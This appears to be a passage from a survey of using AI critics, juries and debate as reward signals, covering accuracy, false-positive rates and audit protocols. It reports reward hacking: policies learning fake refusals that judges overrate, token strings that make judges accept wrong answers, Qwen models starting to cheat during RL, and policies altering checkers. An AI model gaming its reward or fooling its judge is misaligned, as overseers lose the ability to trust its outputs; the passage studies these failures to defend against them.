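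Discussion helped much less than combining the lists. In four of six juries it scored higher than counting every reported fault, and in the other two it scored lower, mostly by one to three points. In the gpt-oss jury, the copies found some errors during discussion that none of them had listed at first. Discussion also produces a single list without duplicates or contradictions, which is easier for a person or a model to use, though the benchmark score doesn't reflect this.

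### Using the faults to repair solutions

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help a model correct its work. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super wrote 64 solutions to each of the 30 problems of AIME 2026, and 80.0% of its answers were right. A jury of four other open models found at least a minor fault in 877 of the 1,920 solutions. Nemotron then tried each of these problems again in two ways, once given only the steps the jury had flagged and once also given the explanations and severity ratings.

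| Answers to the 877 flagged solutions | Right | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the retry | 57.6% | – | – |
| Retry with step numbers | 71.2% | 146 of 372 | 27 of 505 |
| Retry with explanations and severity | 76.2% | 181 of 372 | 18 of 505 |

The explanations and ratings added five points on these solutions. Averaged over problems, the advantage was 4.1 points (95% interval 2.3 to 6.1). Part of this advantage may come from explanations that revealed a corrected value.

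The improvement over the original 57.6% is harder to interpret, because the researchers didn't test a retry without feedback. The flagged solutions included nearly all of the model's wrong answers, so their accuracy was well below its usual 80.0%. A second attempt would probably have done better on average even without feedback.

In the same data, the jury flagged 97% of solutions with wrong answers, but also a third of those with right answers. Some of these surely contained real flaws that didn't affect the result. Rewarding only unflagged solutions would reinforce very few wrong answers but leave many right ones unrewarded.

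### A panel as a reward

Wang and colleagues did not train a policy on the jury's verdicts. They think discussion may be too slow for the usual kind of training, in which the policy's newest answers need grades before the next update. *QED-Nano* needed grades for 1,024 proofs at every training step. At the jury's rates per solution on Hard2Verify, grading them would take about 11,000 model calls and cost about $63 per step. Merging needs four calls per solution and would cost about half as much.

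A panel should in principle be harder to exploit than one critic, because a trick has to work on several models at once. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses what happens when a search picks the answer that a group of critics scores highest. The less correlated the critics' errors are, the less the search can gain from answers that they overrate by chance. If each critic's error has a typical size σ and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average score has a typical size of

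σ × √((1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k)

Averaging nine critics would cut the error by two-thirds if they were independent, but by only about a third at the correlation Kohli found. If every critic overrates the same kind of answer, averaging does not reduce that bias. Judges that were not used to train Liu and colleagues' policy still gave high scores to the fake refusals it had learned, so such shared biases do occur.

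Errors can also be correlated within a GRPO group, so that a critic that misjudges one answer to a question tends to misjudge the others. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 across eight answers to the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of it. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) goes too far in arguing that adding critics to a majority vote does not address this correlation "at all", since critics that misjudge different questions can outvote one another. The claim does hold when the same questions confuse all the critics, which Kohli's results suggest is common.

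### One model objects and another decides

The members of a panel can have different jobs. In a debate, a strong model called the proposer writes an answer, a second copy acts as critic and argues for or against the answer, and a weaker model judges. The hope is that a judge too weak to find a flaw can still recognize one when the critic points it out.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver must infer a rule from examples and apply it to a grid of coloured cells. The judge saw the problem and the answer but couldn't run any tests. The critic was free to agree with the proposer. The researchers compared this setup with "consultancy", in which the proposer defends its answer and no critic objects.

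The next table shows the change from consultancy to debate. Macro-F1 is the average of the judge's F1 scores on correct and wrong answers. The fourth column is calculated from the published counts and is approximate because some runs used slightly different problems or answers. For the last column, Claude Opus read a sample of transcripts in which the judge's verdict was right and recorded how often the judge had checked the answer for itself.

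| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Wrong answers accepted | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Code | +14.0 | 61% → 33% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 49% → 22% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 70% → 47% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | Code | +1.4 | 42% → 42% | 82% → 31% |
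| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 38% → 43% | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings, mainly by reducing false positives. Elasky and colleagues report a reduction of 7.3 to 10 percentage points, measured as a share of all verdicts. As a share of wrong answers, the reduction was roughly 23 to 28 points. The judges rejected correct answers about as rarely as before.

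An objection seems to help only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tests the objection instead of repeating it. In one puzzle, the proposer's grid contained the input pattern twice. Under consultancy, the judge accepted the proposer's explanation. In the debate, the critic objected to the duplicate but later dropped the point. The judge still went back to the examples, found that the pattern appeared only once in each, and rejected the answer.

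gpt-oss-20b did the opposite with a program that gave the wrong output when the input was zero. The critic named exactly this case. The judge replied with a table stating that the program had a special rule for zero, which it didn't, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

The experiment had five pairings, so these conditions are only a plausible hypothesis. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate didn't help, so the experiment can't show whether either one alone would be enough. No person checked Claude's labels of the judges' behaviour, although a drop from 82% to 31% is probably too large to come from labelling errors.

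The size of the gain also depends on how poorly the judge does without debate. Replacing the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model shrank the advantage of debate from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the larger judge did much better under consultancy. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt also improved its results under consultancy, which reduced the advantage to 7.3 points. The elaborate prompt had apparently been leading the judge to reject correct programs.

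In the three successful pairings, the judge was about as accurate as the critic. The critics' own verdicts were wrong 9–22% of the time and the judges' 8–19%. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore have used its verdict directly, without a judge. Debate is meant for developers who don't trust the stronger model and want a weaker but more trustworthy one to make the final decision. The experiment doesn't test that case, because training never rewarded these critics for misleading the judge.

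Debate after the critic's first objection made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the answer and that objection agreed with judges who read the full debate 94–99% of the time. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic had no clear effect with the 35B judge and made the 4B judge worse.

### Mixed results from earlier debates

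Earlier experiments with debate had mixed results. Elasky and colleagues cite studies in which debate helped judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Much of that benefit may have come from the debaters quoting the passage, since it shrank when the judge could read the passage too. In a 2024 study of weak judges who saw the same material as the debaters, debate helped little or not at all.

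In Elasky and colleagues' own first attempt, on a set of Python tasks called BigCodeBench, debate raised the judge's false positive rate to 90%, from 30% when the judge saw only the answer. They blamed the benchmark, and a later audit, done mostly by language models, found problems in 646 of its 1,140 task descriptions and tests. In many cases, both debaters wrote programs that satisfied the description and the judge approved them, but a faulty test rejected them. Some of the judge's apparent errors therefore came from incorrect gold labels.

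Elasky and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the verdicts and didn't train a policy on them. Kenton and colleagues did train a policy, which learned to exploit its judge when it trained without debate. They report that training with debate reduced the hacking. If the critic's reward depended on convincing the judge, training would also favor persuasive objections, whether or not they were correct. Even without that incentive, the critics objected to correct programs in 3–11% of all the programming debates, often by tracing the code incorrectly. A judge that can't run the program may find such a trace convincing, so it needs some way to check objections, as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does for proofs.

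## How to test a critic before and during training

Developers often choose a critic by its accuracy on a fixed set of labelled answers, because measuring this is much faster than training a policy with the critic. This method works only if the more accurate critic also trains the better policy.

### Does accuracy on a fixed test predict training results?

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) benchmarked critics that judge an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. They then trained policies with GRPO using five critics that had scored 61%, 67%, 81%, 92% and 95% on the benchmark. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, critics at or below 81% left the policy worse than before training, and those at or above 92% improved it.

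A critic's accuracy therefore only roughly predicted whether training with it would help or harm the policy. No critic scored between 81% and 92%, so the threshold between harm and benefit could lie anywhere in that range, and it may differ for another policy.

The harm done by the 81% critic doesn't fit the theory of random errors, which predicts that a critic with a positive J will slow learning without making the policy worse. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, J is twice the accuracy minus 1, so 81% accuracy gives a J of 0.62, and even 61% gives 0.22. The critics' errors were probably systematic, or the policies' answers were harder to judge than those in the benchmark. Yan and colleagues did not test for reward hacking, and their benchmark excludes proofs, so 92% accuracy can't be taken as a safe level for a critic that has to find errors without a reference answer.

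A much more accurate critic can also make little difference in training. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to decide whether a response matches an answer key. Their 7-billion-parameter model was right on 97.5% of a test with four types of question, while the rule-based checker Math-Verify was right on 65.9%. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that a policy trained with xVerify as the reward scored only 0.8 points higher than one trained with Math-Verify.

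Part of the explanation is that Math-Verify did worst on multiple-choice and classification questions. The gap was much smaller on mathematics, where Math-Verify scored 86.7% and xVerify 96.4%. Policies also adapt to a strict checker. Gupta and Joshi note that one learned to put its answer in the kind of box that Math-Verify looks for, which would prevent many wrongful rejections. A fixed test contains answers from models that never trained against the checker, so it counts errors that a policy can soon learn to avoid.

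Some critics train better policies without being more accurate. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen policies on medical and science questions. A judge either marked each rubric criterion true or false, or rated it from 0 to 10. Policies trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 in which gpt-oss-20b was the judge. But in all four settings, this judge's ratings matched the gold labels less often than its true-or-false verdicts did.

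Ratings probably helped because they produced fewer ties. If two answers partly meet a criterion but one meets it more fully, a true-or-false judge may give both the same reward, and GRPO then can't learn which is better. For example, if six answers in a group of eight earn 0.8 and the other two earn 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings the researchers examined.

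The gains were small, averaging about one point out of 100 with gpt-oss-20b, and some were no larger than the variation between runs. The gold labels came from a vote of three models. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, also graded the trained policies, so its biases influenced both the labels and the grades.

### How many rewarded answers are correct

A critic's accuracy on a fixed test isn't enough to predict what share of the answers it rewards in training will be correct, because that also depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose a critic accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so it scores 85% on a test with equal numbers of each. If only 10 of the policy's 100 answers are correct, the critic rewards 9 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, so only a third of the rewarded answers are correct.

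The general rule is

odds after acceptance = odds before × (share of correct answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

Here the odds before judging are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5, so the odds after judging are 1 to 2.

A less accurate critic can do much better on this measure. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its accuracy on a balanced test would be 79%. If 10 of 100 answers were correct, it would accept about six correct answers and two wrong ones, so 77% of the rewarded answers would be correct. But the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, and the model might accept naturally occurring errors more often.

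Gupta and Joshi found conflicting advice on whether developers should aim for few false positives or a high J. The better choice may depend on how often the policy is right. In Rad and colleagues' equation for random errors, learning speed is proportional to J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the critic's rewards. When 10% of answers are correct, J/σ is 2.2 for AceMath-7B-RM, the stricter critic, and 1.6 for the critic in the first example. When half are correct, the figures are 1.3 and 1.4. By this equation, the policy learns faster with the stricter critic while most of its answers are wrong, but that advantage disappears as the policy improves.

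If a critic gives scores, its highest scores need to be tested separately. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses two methods that use a critic to choose among many answers. One keeps the answer with the highest score, and the other samples answers until one scores above a threshold. The researchers prove that the accuracy of both methods depends on the critic's ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold changes. They also show that with unlimited compute, accuracy depends on the slope of the curve near its origin, where the critic accepts almost no wrong answers.

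The table compares two invented critics that behave identically at a lenient threshold. It again assumes that 10% of the policy's answers are correct.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with high, medium and low scores | 50%, 40%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| Wrong answers with high, medium and low scores | 1%, 19%, 80% | 10%, 10%, 80% |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct, accepting high and medium scores | 33% | 33% |
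| Share of accepted answers that are correct, accepting only high scores | 85% | 36% |

The two AUCs are close, but a stricter threshold helps far more with critic A. Dorner and colleagues also prove that results from sampling a few answers generally can't predict results from sampling many. Their experiments, which used Qwen and Llama models on GSM8K and MATH-500, didn't train the policy. The same concern probably applies to reinforcement learning, since training moves a policy towards the answers that the critic scores highest.

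### What a perfect test score can't rule out

Measuring a very low false positive rate takes many wrong answers. If a critic's true rate is f, the chance that it accepts none of 300 wrong traces is

(1 − f)^300

When f is 1%, this chance is about 5%. A critic that makes no errors on the test could therefore still have a false positive rate of up to about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

If a policy fails all 16 attempts at each of 600 hard problems during training, a critic with a 1% false positive rate would reward about 96 of the 9,600 attempts. Most of those 96 would be the only accepted attempt in their group, so GRPO would give them the largest possible advantage.

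To rule out that a critic accepts more than 0.1% of wrong traces, a developer would need to test it on about 3,000 wrong traces and find that it accepts none. At DeltaBench's labelling cost of $15 a trace, this would cost $45,000. The calculation assumes that the traces are independent. If 300 traces come from only 50 problems, many may contain the same mistake, and the test provides less evidence than 300 independent traces would.

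### A test protocol

Even a large test measures errors only on the kinds of answers it contains. The table lists nine tests and the failure that each can reveal. Developers can run the first five before training, but the other four require a training run.

| Test | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Use natural errors from current strong models | The critic catches only crude or planted mistakes |
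| Label individual steps | The critic rejects solutions for the wrong reason, or accepts right answers with invalid reasoning |
| Match the lengths of correct and wrong traces | The critic judges by length |
| Report false positive and false negative rates separately | A good average conceals a critic that accepts most errors |
| Reword answers and submit answers without content | The critic rewards style or stock phrases |
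| Label new samples of the policy's own answers | The critic gets worse as the policy changes |
| Log a gold reward beside the critic's | The critic's reward rises while true quality stalls or falls |
| Train a control policy on the true reward | The policy couldn't have learned even from a perfect critic |
| Repeat the run with several model families | The result depends on one family's earlier training |

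### Testing before training

Testing critics on natural errors from strong models is important because critics miss these more often than weak models' errors. Testing them on difficult questions is important too. Gupta and Joshi report that on hard items in Yan and colleagues' benchmark, general language models lost about 20 points of accuracy, while the best systems lost 8. They also report that the critics tested by Zhou, Xu and colleagues rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of questions, but 0.6% on the easiest. An average over all questions would hide this difference. A policy trained with such a critic would often get no reward for solving the problems it most needs to learn.

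Trace length can make a poor critic look good. Wrong traces often come from harder problems and are longer, so a critic that rejected every long trace would score well without following any reasoning. Developers can prevent this by pairing a correct and a wrong trace of similar length for the same problem. They should still include traces as long as the longest ones the policy will write, and report error rates for each range of lengths.

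The critic should also read the traces in the same form as it will in training. In *VerifyBench*, a different benchmark with the same name, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave critics either the whole response or only the extracted final answer. The critics were highly sensitive to this choice, and some failed to give a valid verdict when limited to eight tokens. The benchmark's responses averaged 4,553 tokens and covered university-level science as well as mathematics. One 9-billion-parameter version of xVerify scored 89% on it, although another of the same size had scored 97% on xVerify's own test.

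Rewording an answer without changing its mathematics tests whether a critic's score depends on style, as it partly did for the policy trained on the Skywork PRM. The untrained policy's answers should be reworded in the same way for comparison. A second test keeps the style but changes the mathematics, for example by altering one number so that the conclusion no longer follows. A good critic's score should change little in the first test and fall sharply in the second.

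Testing a critic with content-free answers requires a fresh search each time, since a critic can learn to reject a known list of tricks. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers searched for short token strings that make judges accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned a judge to reject the strings they had found. During GRPO training, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42 over ten runs, and none collapsed because of false positives. Yet a new search found strings that the improved judges still accepted 9–31% of the time.

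### Measuring again as the policy changes

To track a critic's error rates during training, developers need trusted labels for some of the policy's latest answers. If they check only the answers that the critic judged with low confidence, they will miss the mistakes it made with high confidence.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for systems that combine a check that uses few resources with one that uses many. The paper's method accepts answers that score high on the first check, rejects those that score low and sends the rest to the second check. It also sends a small random share of the answers it would otherwise accept or reject. Without these random checks, the system might accept almost every answer and get no evidence that it was wrong.

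Suppose a critic accepts 10,000 answers and an expert audits 200 of them, chosen at random. If 6 are wrong, the estimated share of wrong answers among those accepted is 3%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 6%. The false positive rate is the share of all wrong answers that the critic accepted, so it also depends on how many wrong answers the critic rejected. If it rejected another 10,000 answers, and an estimated 80% of those were wrong based on a second audit, the false positive rate is about 300 / 8,300, or 3.6%.

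Audits have to continue throughout training, because a policy may discover an exploit late. Gupta and Joshi cite two runs in which the training reward and the true reward diverged, one around step 250 and the other around step 450. When a policy can alter its checker, early attempts at cheating may fail and become rare before a later one succeeds. A few clean audits in the middle of a run are therefore weak evidence about the rest of it.

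Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Verifine*, used a gold score to decide when a critic needs new human labels. Their policies control vehicles or robots and explain their decisions in words, and a judge scores the explanations. A second judge, which can compare explanations with human-written ones, scores the policy on a fixed set of situations. The researchers calculate

G = |change in the first judge's reward − change in the second judge's score|

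If the first judge's reward rises by six points and the second judge's score rises by one, the gap G is 5. When G is large or progress stalls, human reviewers check some of the newest policy's outputs, and the researchers revise the judge. They then retest it on earlier cases to make sure the revision hasn't brought back an old error.

The second judge gave the untrained driving policy a score of 60.6. The policy trained with the first version of the judge scored 67.3, and the one trained with the third version scored 71.6. Each policy started from the same model, but the researchers also used the judge to choose the training data, so better rewards may explain only part of the gain.

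G stays small if both judges make the same mistake. In Liu and colleagues' writing experiment, for example, the gold judge also approved fake refusals. Zhou and colleagues also chose uncertain and inconsistent cases for people to review. These cases help improve a judge, but measuring its error rate requires a random sample.

An auditor that never sees the judge's verdicts can provide another check. Gupta and Joshi report that one such AI agent identified all six hacked runs in Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments with planted biases. Those biases rewarded visible features, such as self-praise. An agent would probably find subtle mathematical errors harder to notice.

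### Control runs and model families

A run with the true reward shows how much the policy could have learned from a perfect critic. Wang's smaller policy could have learned almost nothing. A run with random rewards shows how much the policy improves without useful feedback. Suppose a policy starts at 30% accuracy and reaches 42% with the true reward, 36% with the critic and 34% with random rewards. Training with the critic raised accuracy by six points, but random rewards raised it by four, so the critic's verdicts added only two points, compared with eight for the true reward.

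Medical advice and creative writing have no true reward to use as a control. Developers could train on a related task with answer keys, but this wouldn't show what errors the judge makes on the open-ended task.

Each condition needs several training runs. In one experiment on mathematics problems, half of the runs exploited the critic. At that rate, there is a one-in-eight chance that none of three runs will.

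Different model families may also respond differently to the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe six models trained on examples in which only 1.2% of the traces contained cheating. During later reinforcement learning, two Qwen models began to cheat within 100 steps and lost most of their real ability. The others, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all. A developer who tested only Llama would have thought the training setup was much safer than it was.

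### Comparison with a published reporting list

Gupta and Joshi end their survey with a list of what researchers should report: the critic's exact version and settings, both error rates at the start and end of training, the results of adversarial tests, and how often the critic fails to give a valid verdict. They also recommend a trusted reward alongside the training reward, repeated runs, more than one model family, and a control with random rewards.

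The list is meant to make studies comparable, so it includes less measurement during a run. Error rates at the start and end can show that a critic got worse, but a developer can't use them to decide when to stop. The list also covers all kinds of automatic reward, including answer checkers and program tests, and doesn't specifically require step labels or traces of matched length, which are both needed to test a critic of long reasoning.

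Some of its items would improve the protocol above. One is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A policy trained on wrong labels from its own mistakes scored below the untrained model on it when k was greater than 1. Gupta and Joshi also ask for results on each problem, because an average can hide losses. In one study of models trained on their own majority answers, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% were newly learned, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

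For models trained in this way, the list separates label accuracy from reward accuracy. In one case, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. When the majority answer was wrong, other wrong answers rarely matched it, so the method correctly gave them no reward. Measuring only label accuracy would have underestimated the training signal.

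For the final evaluation, developers should use benchmarks published after the model's training data was collected. They should also report results for both the best and the last saved versions of the policy, because reporting only the best could hide a later collapse.

### What testing costs

Human labels are by far the most expensive part of testing a critic of long reasoning. Chen and colleagues paid $13.09 for GPT-4o to judge all 6,122 responses in their test set, less than DeltaBench paid people to label a single trace. But comparing a response with an answer key is much easier than finding every error in a trace.

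Kiyani and colleagues' method uses a lightweight check to reduce the number of resource-intensive ones. The reduction depends on how well the lightweight check separates likely successes from likely failures. If it always reported the average chance of success, it would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to examine. On small sudoku puzzles, applying the resource-intensive check to every step solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.32 such checks per puzzle. Their method solved 43.1% with 2.87, or 46% fewer. On the hardest mathematics problems, it solved 60% with 2 resource-intensive checks per problem, while using only resource-intensive checks solved 63.5% with 2.8.

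The researchers prove that their method keeps both error rates near chosen targets, even when the questions and the model change. The guarantee is loose for a typical audit budget. With 9,600 wrong answers and random checks on 10% of confident decisions, the formula allows the false positive rate to exceed its target by about 10 percentage points, but in their experiments the rates settled much closer to the 15% target. The guarantee also covers only the average over all answers, so the error rate on a small group of hard problems could be much higher.

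### Who labels traces that experts find hard

Chen and colleagues saved human effort on their training data by having GPT-4o label every response twice. People checked all of the test data, but only the training responses that involved difficult mathematics problems or had two different labels. This division is sensible because, if only models labelled the test data, mistakes they shared would be scored as correct.

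Some labels require much less expertise than others. Li and colleagues' annotators compared responses with reference answers and had agreement scores between 0.88 and 0.92, while the two experts who marked olympiad proofs for Ospanov and colleagues often disagreed. Problems with known final answers can make an expert's work easier. If the final answer is wrong, the expert knows the solution contains an error and only has to find it, but a solution with a correct answer still needs a full reading.

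Label errors also limit how low a false positive rate a test can confirm. If 3% of the traces labelled as wrong are sound, a perfect critic will accept them and appear to have a 3% false positive rate. Experts can reread every trace that was labelled as wrong but accepted by the critic, which is practical when there are only a few. This won't reveal traces where the critic and the original label are both incorrect.

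Zhou and colleagues let people change their scores after reading the judge's explanation, because human judgement can be wrong. But a convincing wrong explanation could also persuade people to change a correct label. It is safer to have two experts label each trace before they see the critic's verdict, and to keep those first labels when they later discuss a disagreement.

Experts may still be unable to decide whether some traces are sound. Leaving these traces out would remove many of the hardest cases and make the critic look better than it is. Suppose experts agree that 270 traces are wrong and can't decide about another 30, and the critic accepts 3 of the 270 and 12 of the 30. If those 12 are sound and the other 18 are wrong, the critic's false positive rate is 3 / 288, or about 1%. If the 12 are wrong and the 18 are sound, the rate is 15 / 282, or about 5%. The developer can report both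 figures. Spending more expert time on the 12 accepted traces would narrow the range most.
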